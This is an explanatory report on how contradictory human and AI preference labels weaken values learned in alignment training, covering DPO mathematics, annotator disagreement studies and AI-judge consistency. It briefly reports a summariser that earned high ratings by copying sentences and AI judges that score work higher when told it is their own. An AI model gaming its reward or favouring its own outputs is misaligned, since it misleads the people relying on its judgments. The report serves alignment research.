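# Contradictory Preference Labels and the Weakening of Learned Values in AI Alignment Training

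## What is a preference label, and how does training turn it into a preference?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt was judged better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels because they want responses to have qualities, such as tact and clarity, that no simple program can check. A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Later training on preference labels makes the model more likely to respond in the way the labels favour. This later training is part of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

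Preference labels often contradict one another. Two people may favour opposite responses to the same question, or one person may reward frankness in one conversation and penalise it in the next. A model can still learn a preference from such labels, but the preference will be weaker than if the labels had agreed.

### From a click to a training record

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father's cancer has spread, and asks whether treatment can still cure it. The developer has the model write two responses. The blunt one opens with "Almost certainly not" and then gives survival figures. The tactful one begins with how hard the news must be, explains what treatment can still do, and gives the same answer in its fourth sentence. A person called an annotator reads both and picks the tactful one. That choice is the label, and the prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference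 pair.

Annotators may grade how much better one response is than the other instead of just choosing between them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces annotators to favor one response. Developers usually reduce these grades to a binary signal before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. In Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the format guide for the training library TRL, a preference record consists of the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is only the less bad of the two.

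### How a score stands in for a preference

A pile of verdicts says nothing directly about a response that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore fit a model that gives every response a score, in such a way that the scores reproduce the verdicts. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way to rate tournament players. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the margin, the score of A minus the score of B:

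P(A preferred to B) = σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A margin of zero gives 50%. The margin for a given probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If 90% of verdicts favour the tactful response, the odds are nine to one and the margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. A 60% preference gives a margin of only about 0.4, and a 100% preference would require an infinite margin. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

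A reward model is a model that learns such scores from labels, and in practice it is itself a language model with its final layer changed to put out a single number. Training adjusts it to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each label the loss is

−ln σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

so it is large when the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead. The pull that a label exerts on the margin equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite verdict. This is how a 90% preference settles at 2.2. Take a hundred labels on the medical pair, ninety for tact and ten for bluntness. At a margin of 2.2 each of the ninety pulls upwards with a strength of 0.1, because the reward model already expects that verdict, while each of the ten pulls downwards with a strength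 of 0.9. Ninety times 0.1 equals ten times 0.9, and the margin stops moving.

Real datasets rarely have a hundred labels on one pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, to save money. For a single label taken by itself, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Other labels limit the margin because a reward model scores a response by features it shares with other responses. If one annotator prefers tact about cancer and another prefers bluntness about a kidney stone, their labels push the score for tact in opposite directions, even though no two people judged the same pair.

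### Two routes from scores to behaviour

A reward model only scores responses, so making a chatbot more tactful takes a further training step. The older method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training makes whatever earned a high reward more probable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a learned reward could drive this process for Atari games and simulated robots. Their annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. With 60,000 comparisons, they trained a summariser that annotators liked very much but that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The team suspected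 that some annotators had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used the same method for InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the responses of its version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning on a reward model needs a brake. The reward model has learned from a certain range of text, and outside that range its scores mean little, so a language model that chases them without restraint can drift into high-scoring nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

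reward = score − β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is a copy of the language model from before preference training, kept unchanged for comparison. The setting β controls how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The logarithm in this formula, averaged over many responses, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

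With the penalty in place, the best possible outcome has an exact form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made it the starting point of the newer route:

new probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Read from right to left, the equation turns scores into behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues read it from left to right. If the ideal model's probabilities follow from the scores, then the scores follow from the probabilities: a response's score is β × ln(new probability / reference probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The margin between two responses can thus be written with nothing but the probabilities of two language models, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

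−ln σ(β ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. This is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains the language model straight from the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The two routes can end in different places in practice, since one samples fresh responses during training and the other, in its original form, works through a fixed set of pairs. Their target is the same.

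Under the shared target, the odds between two responses to one prompt are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(margin / β), because Z cancels. The table applies this to the medical pair.

| Verdicts for the tactful response | Margin | Odds multiplied by, at β = 1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 | 59,000 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 3.5 billion |

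The margin measures the evidence for departing from the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that departure. A small margin produces a small change, and a margin of zero leaves the model as blunt or as tactful as it was before. Suppose the reference model wrote only these two responses, each half the time. If 90% of annotators preferred the tactful one, training with β = 1 would produce a model that is tactful nine times in ten, matching the split among the annotators.

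The last column is a reason to be careful with the word "small". At β = 0.1, a value used in a summarisation experiment in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), even a 60% preference makes the ideal model tactful about 98% of the time, so losing margin does not always change visible behaviour much. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) explains that as β approaches zero, the ideal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and as β grows without limit, it stays at the reference model. Real models do not reach the ideal, so readers should not expect odds of billions to one from an actual chatbot. Developers often stop training early to keep a model from fitting the quirks of its data, which is why *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025)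 analyses a limited number of training steps.

Experiments support the direction of the effect. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them automatically, and paired the best with the worst. They then added an equal number of pairs whose translations had almost the same score. Models trained with DPO on the mixture stayed closer to the reference model than models trained on the clear pairs alone, and their best translations were worse.

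### Preference labels among other training signals in 2026

Developers no longer use preference labels for everything. When a computer can check a response, as with a mathematical result or a program that must pass a test, they can reward correctness directly, and *PaperGym* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to training models to reason. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert presents preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two tones is kinder. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes checked rewards as reliable but limited to checkable outcomes, while preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque.

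Developers now also use written principles for some of this work, though often to produce preference labels rather than to replace them. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good response. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers use rubrics both as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and to build preference pairs. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) is an example of the second use. For each instruction, a model writes eight responses, and an AI judge, a language model that stands in for the annotator, scores each response twice against the rubric. The best and worst responses form a preference pair if their average scores differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lambert notes that it is not public how much of the preference data behind the latest commercial models comes from people and how much from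 AI judges.

### Four kinds of contradiction

Now suppose the medical pair appears in the dataset a second time, with the blunt response marked as chosen. At least four events could have produced this second label.

An annotator who misreads a response or clicks on the wrong one may produce a flipped label, which is the reverse of the correct one. Chowdhury and colleagues model this by assuming that each true preference is reversed with probability ε, the flip rate, which is less than one half. The idea only makes sense where a correct label exists.

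In a tie, neither response wins. If two responses differ only by a comma, an annotator whose scale has no middle option must still pick one, and a hundred annotators would split roughly in half. The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. It can represent two responses as equally good by giving them a score difference of zero, but it still treats each label as a win for one of them.

An annotator can also contradict himself. He may read both responses carefully each time and still pick the tactful one on Monday and the blunt one on Thursday, because he has no settled view on how a chatbot should talk about death, or because his view shifts with his mood or with the conversation he labelled just before. Lambert lists such drift among the reasons human preferences don't meet the conditions economists need to represent them by a single score.

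Finally, two annotators may hold different values. One may believe that a frightened son should get a plain answer first, while the other believes he should first hear some comfort. Each would give the same verdict again next week, and neither has made a mistake. A disagreement is a value conflict if it remains when both annotators judge carefully and consistently.

Asking the annotators to label the same responses again would help a lot to distinguish these cases. An annotator who made a mistake would usually correct it, tied responses would keep splitting the vote, an undecided annotator would switch between answers, and the two annotators with different values would repeat their original choices. But this requires repeated labels and a record of who gave them, and the standard preference record has no field for the annotator's identity or for a tie. Im and Li define mislabelled and uncertain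 preferences with different mathematics, but both enter training in the same form, as a triplet of prompt, preferred response and rejected response.

Some developers record more than which option an annotator preferred. Christiano and colleagues let annotators declare two clips equally good, stored that verdict as half a vote for each, and left out pairs that an annotator could not compare. They also assumed that 10% of verdicts were random, because people make errors even when one clip is obviously better. Chen and colleagues report that Meta's developers discarded pairs with similar responses for Llama 3. Discarding those pairs doesn't address annotators' mistakes or value conflicts, which can also occur when the responses are very different. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one verdict for most comparisons, and acknowledged that repeated labels could have shown them where their contractors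 disagreed. When they measured agreement between contractors, it was about 73%.

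## How often do human labels contradict each other, and why?

Two people who judge the same pair of responses pick the same one roughly 60 to 80% of the time. The 73% for OpenAI's contractors falls within that range. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled its data only about 63% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites this figure as a sign of poor labels. Disagreements include ties, changes of mind and differences of taste as well as mistakes, so subtracting the agreement rate from 100% doesn't give the rate of noise. Some published noise rates don't measure agreement between people.

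### What the published rates measure

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, meaning that they disagree with a ground truth such as an expert's verdict. The numbers come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which measured how often annotators agreed with each other and had no ground truth for this measurement. The annotators were 58 people, mostly graduate students and none of them crowd workers, who compared chatbot responses to MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. On the first part, two annotators picked the same winner 81% of the time if neither had declared a tie. With ties as a third possible verdict, they agreed 63% of the time. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives 19% and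 37%.

Part of the gap between those two numbers arises because people agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. Two people guessing at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. *Rating Roulette* (2025) corrects for chance agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 0 when people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It reports that human judges on MT-bench agree 83% of the time but have an alpha of only 0.48, far below the 0.8 that researchers usually ask for.

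The estimates for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, compare each label with a model's output. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels, shuffled into different orders, and averaged the ten margins (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models tended to score the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. Many more pairs had margins close to zero. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two responses are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) suggests treating such pairs as ties, which seems right.

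Wang and colleagues checked their method against GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on pairs that the reward models had not trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest margins, 54% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the most negative margins. GPT-4 and the reward models therefore usually both contradict the annotator on the pairs with the most negative margins. This is good evidence that those labels are unusual, but weaker evidence that they are wrong. Suppose seven in ten annotators prefer the tactful reply to the man whose father has cancer, and three in ten prefer the blunt one. A reward model that has learned these preferences perfectly gives the tactful reply the higher score, so it contradicts three labels in ten even though no annotator made a mistake. If GPT-4 also prefers the tactful reply, it will contradict the same labels.

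*RLTHF* (2025) also reports 25% for HH-RLHF, and 20% for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The matching HH-RLHF figure adds only limited support, because *RLTHF* follows the method of Wang and colleagues, which trains a reward model on the full set of labels and then uses it to judge those same labels. *RLTHF* reverses every label that the reward model contradicts and uses the result as ground truth for its experiments.

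*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate for HH-RLHF, 39%. It used Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels look wrong given a trained classifier's predictions. The estimate is the fraction of samples that Cleanlab flagged (125,334 of 321,600), with no human check. There are about twice as many samples as pairs, which suggests that the program evaluated each response separately. If so, the method suits this dataset badly, because a good response that lost to a better one is labelled "rejected", and a classifier that never sees the better one will reasonably predict "chosen". Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, where annotators scored each response separately, and 48% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset.

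| Data | Rate | Who or what disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | 27% | One contractor and another |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 37% | Crowd workers and Anthropic researchers |
| MT-bench, ties left out | 19% | One skilled annotator and another |
| MT-bench, ties counted | 37% | One skilled annotator and another |
| HH-RLHF | about 25% | The label and ten reward models trained on the labels |
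| HH-RLHF | 39% | The label and an automatic error finder |

### Why a disagreement rate is not a flip rate

Suppose that every pair has a correct label and that each annotator independently reverses it with probability ε, the flip rate. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them errs, so

disagreement rate = 2ε(1 − ε)

Under these assumptions, a disagreement rate of 19% implies a flip rate of about 11%, and InstructGPT's 27% implies about 16%. The flip rate for Anthropic's crowd workers depends on how often the researchers err. It is 37% if the researchers never err and about 25% if both groups err equally often.

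The same 19% disagreement rate could also arise with no flipped labels. It would appear if, on every pair, 89% of people had a settled preference for one response and 11% for the other, or if 38% of pairs were ties that people decided at random and everyone agreed on the rest. The disagreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases from flipped labels. A researcher who enters 19% as ε in a formula is assuming that flipped labels caused the disagreement, and is also using nearly double the flip rate that this assumption implies.

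A dataset with more labels per pair will also show more contested pairs, even if its annotators are no worse. If two annotators disagree on 19% of pairs and their errors are independent, four such annotators will fail to agree unanimously on about 36%.

### Ten reasons to disagree

Finding out why annotators disagree requires reading the pairs they labeled, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did for two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. The datasets' creators gave them the individual labels behind the published averages. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted the difference between two scores into a preference, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

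They called a pair diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, approximately. The rule excludes many near-ties, where annotators lean weakly in different directions. Under a stricter rule, which requires each response to have at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs still diverged. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 omits the pairs with the most disagreement, so a developer who downloads it sees less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

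The team drew up its list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three authors then each coded 50 new pairs per dataset and could assign several causes to a pair. Their agreement was moderate. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was just under 0.6 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

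| Cause | What the annotators could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the response assumes the user knows | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Which of two valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
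| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake or garbled passage matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because the average pair has more than one cause of disagreement. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. One MultiPref user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets 356 words in one response and 53 in the other. An example of an underspecified task is the HelpSteer2 prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes the database program, while the other starts to play the part. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due more to its prompts than to its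 annotators, since some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to test harmlessness.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual predilections and not from annotators' errors. Their evidence supports only part of that claim.

The pairs differ in ways that sensible people could disagree about. But the coders worked from the responses and did not ask the annotators for their reasons, so they could not tell whether each annotator had a lasting preference about those differences. They could see that one response was 300 words longer than the other, for example, but not whether the length affected anyone's choice. The list also has no entry for an annotator who misread or clicked the wrong button. Its "errors" are faults in the responses, which one annotator may overlook and another may forgive, so the coding could not have found many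 mistakes by annotators even if there were some.

### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Each MultiPref pair went to four different people, so the dataset cannot show whether one person would choose the same response twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from that problem in *Position*, arguing that developers should find out whether an annotator's answer expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. Survey researchers have worried about this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random.

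Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment, and it may be different next time. A measurement artifact is an answer distorted by a measurement failure, such as when the annotator misunderstood the scale or did not read a response. A genuine preference is a real attitude, although it may still be loosely formed. The types range from providing no information about values to providing a lot, and the team would, for example, exclude non-attitudes from training but keep genuine preferences.

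The team proposes to tell the types apart by asking again with something irrelevant changed. A temporal consistency test repeats the same item later. A framing test rewords the item without changing its meaning, and an order test swaps the positions of the two responses. A cross-item test asks different questions about the same value to see whether the annotator takes a coherent position. An annotator who repeats an earlier choice between two responses only half the time is no more consistent than someone choosing at random. On a 100-point scale, the team counts two ratings as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other.

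These tests can't detect when annotators consistently interpret the same question differently, a limitation Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every test, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values even though they answered different questions.

#### Two datasets and their limits

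Few preference datasets show the same item to the same person twice. The team therefore used PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Both collect ratings on scales of about 100 points rather than choices between two responses, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

In a first count, the paper reports that the same annotator gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart in 36% of 673 comparisons in PluriHarms. For PRISM, the figure was 20% of 683 comparisons in the main analysis and 55% of 43,933 in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. All three percentages may include differences that are not self-contradictions. Of the 136 PRISM cases behind the 20% figure, only 65 involved identical responses; in the others, the annotator may have liked one response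 more than another. In about 106 of the 240 PluriHarms cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator gave the higher rating to the prompt that the research team itself judged more harmful.

In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which one annotator had given identical responses from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different standards of judgment conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

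One annotator scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These scores do not seem to express any coherent preference. Another annotator scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. An annotator scored a response that only repeated the user's words at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

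All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, similar small talk or factual questions, and none concerned a contested value or a matter of opinion. This is partly a result of the coding, because the researchers looked for non-attitudes where they could imagine no reason for a preference. The coding also limits what the sample can show about moral questions, which made up only four of the 44 cases. The researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent, so the 57% figure is the share of non-attitudes among those contradictions and does not measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

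PluriHarms compared annotators' ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of annotators' ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. On the other four, 8% of ratings clearly reversed the researcher's ordering.

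In the most dramatic example, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The two requests may not be quite equivalent, though, since the average rating also fell, from 80 to 65. A better example is a pair of requests about reverse-engineering an app, which had almost the same average rating, 48 and 49, even though 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points. Their changes largely cancelled out, as one would expect if the wording affected people differently.

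#### The reversed harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the verdict of a group. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random selection of the annotator's ratings

The ratio is well below 1 when an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, and near 1 when those ratings vary as much as the annotator's ratings in general. Most annotators had ratios below 1. The half with lower ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. This difference matters because errors in one direction don't cancel when a developer averages many labels.

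The headline result is that filtering out annotators with high ratios reversed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The team repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted a rating above the middle of the scale as a vote for "harmful". In the detailed account, however, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, compared with draws from all annotators. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or 17 and 11 combined out of about 150. If it is the combined figure, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts.

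A deeper problem is that the ratio can mistake careful distinctions for inconsistency. An annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 and every prompt about finance at 10, whatever it asks for, has a very low ratio. Someone who separates a worried parent's question about self-harm from a request for instructions has a higher one, although their judgment may be more careful and just as repeatable. If the ratio does make this mistake, filtering by it removes people with a different and perhaps more permissive standard, and the reversed verdicts are partly a value conflict that the filter has settled in favour of one side. The team's statistical model is consistent with this, since the theme accounted for more of the variation in the ratio than the annotator did. Age, politics, education and the other traits the team tested explained almost none of it.

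#### The objections

One of the objections Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that a richer statistical model, with a separate error rate for each annotator, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that a non-attitude and a constructed preference need different treatment, and that a model of random error fits badly when the less consistent annotators tend to be more permissive. The first reply is sound, but the second depends on the inconsistency ratio and so has the same problems.

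A simpler objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. The team responds that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. But a person can pass a check and still lose focus after rating many greetings, so carelessness remains a plausible explanation for some of the non-attitudes. The distinction may matter little to a developer, because neither kind of answer provides information about values.

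The team points out that averaging over a large dataset removes random errors but not systematic ones, and concedes that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce better reward models. Repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add $250, which is a good answer to anyone who objects that the tests cost too much. The team also accepts that human preferences may become less central to training, but expects them to remain important for safety, personalisation and evaluation.

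### How far both accounts can be true

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement between people, and Ghafouri and colleagues measured disagreement within a person. The two are connected. For a given pair, let p be the probability that a particular annotator picks the first response. If that annotator judges the pair twice, independently, the two labels conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over annotators gives

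disagreement between people = average self-disagreement + 2 × variance of p between people

The first term on the right measures instability and the second measures lasting differences. There would be no lasting differences if annotators contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other, and all the disagreement would be lasting if they never contradicted themselves. Neither study has both quantities for the same pairs, so how much of MultiPref's 39% comes from each term is still unknown.

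Firm tastes and the lack of any real opinion can both produce contradictory labels. When two responses differ greatly in length, two people with firm tastes may make opposite choices, and so may one person who has never thought about length and decides by mood. Zhang and colleagues would code both cases as verbosity. Their evidence does make it unlikely that most contradictions are accidental errors. In PluriHarms, most ratings held up when the wording changed, so it is unlikely that most judgments lack a real opinion behind them. PRISM does contain non-attitudes, but they cluster on small talk and facts, where a developer has little to learn about values.

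When annotators disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The annotators said yes in 75% of cases, but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Many people, it seems, can see the case for the other response and still prefer their own. The 34% is only a rough guide to how many choices were unsettled, because an annotator who was persuaded by an explanation might not have wavered without one.

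On the medical pair, a 60 to 40 split in favour of tact could mean that 40% of annotators would always choose bluntness, or that every annotator would choose it 40% of the time. With one label from each person, the two datasets look the same, and a reward model learns the same margin of 0.4 from either.

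## How consistent are the labels that AI systems give?

If each person labels a pair only once, nobody can tell whether a label reflects a stable preference or indecision. Consistency is easy to test in an AI judge, because a developer can send it the same pair fifty times without it remembering its earlier answers. AI judges contradict themselves mostly on pairs whose responses are close in quality. Combining repeated judgments removes much of this inconsistency, but it doesn't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time.

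To get a label, the developer gives the judge a prompt that contains an instruction, the user's question and the two responses, marked A and B. The judge usually writes a short explanation that ends in a verdict, and a program records the letter. Like any language model, the judge assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. A different draw early in the explanation can lead to the opposite verdict. A setting called temperature controls how likely the judge is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, so in principle its verdict never changes for the same prompt.

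### Fifty runs on the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The pairs were deliberately similar in quality, with the two sides averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored each response separately. For each pair, Yagubyan calculated the share of runs that differed from the judge's most common verdict. The paper calls this the flip rate, but it differs from ε, which counts labels that reverse a correct one. A judge that returns the same wrong verdict 50 times would have a flip rate of zero, so "minority share" is a safer name.

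The average minority share was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but few pairs were near the average. The medians were 4% and 6%, and for each judge the share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. The share ranged from 0 to 46% for GPT-4o-mini and reached 56% for GPT-4.1-mini on one reasoning question. A minority share can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict.

At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to small numerical differences in the servers' computations. However, the main experiment shuffled the order of the responses between runs. If the temperature 0 runs did the same, order could also explain some of the remaining inconsistency.

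In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four stronger judges ten times on identical input at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10%. On the items where Gemini's verdict varied at all, it changed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but suspects that servers round numbers differently depending on which other requests they are processing at the same time.

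Newer models still sometimes change their label when given the same prompt again. For *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each prompt twice to five current judge models in October 2026, some of them at their provider's default temperature. On pairs built from real user questions, GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 2% of its verdicts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4% and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 9%.

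### Swapping the responses

A judge may also favour whichever response comes first or last. To separate this bias from random variation, Lukassen and colleagues took the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the responses and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges, and at most 6 for the five judges from 2026.

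*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found more variety among judges released up to April 2026, all run at temperature 0 with built-in reasoning switched off. Swapping the order of the responses changed about 9% of the median judge's verdicts on MT-bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-bench and 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer on JudgeBench than on MT-bench.

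Order effects depend on the task as well as the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, 908 of its verdicts depended on the order. It picked the second response both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. The same model almost never changed its verdict when Ayyagari repeated a prompt, though the tasks were different. Norman and colleagues found the same combination of high repeatability and strong order bias within MT-bench, where Qwen 3 8B was among their most repeatable judges and had the strongest order bias of all 21.

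A judge with no overall order bias can still be sensitive to order if it favours whichever response comes first on some pairs and whichever comes second on others. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), this turned 32.8% of one Claude judge's verdicts into ties. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests that such ties discard little information. Its four judges matched the JudgeBench reference on 60 to 69% of pairs when their verdict stayed the same after the swap, and on 47 to 51% when it changed, which is about chance.

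### Changing the question

Yagubyan also reworded the instruction without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions. The judge's majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. The choice of judge mattered about as much, since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini reached different majority verdicts on seven of the 29 pairs.

A few words in a prompt can shift every AI judge's scores in the same direction. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. The prompt described a set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher scores when told the selection was their own, averaging about 4.9 compared with 4.5. Who had actually chosen the ideas made almost no difference.

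An AI judge's scores for individual responses can also contradict its direct comparisons between them. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce these contradictions by rewarding a judge during training when its scores and comparisons agree. The full training, which also targets order and length effects, raised an eight-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human annotators from 70% to 77%. Without the consistency reward, agreement reached 74.5%.

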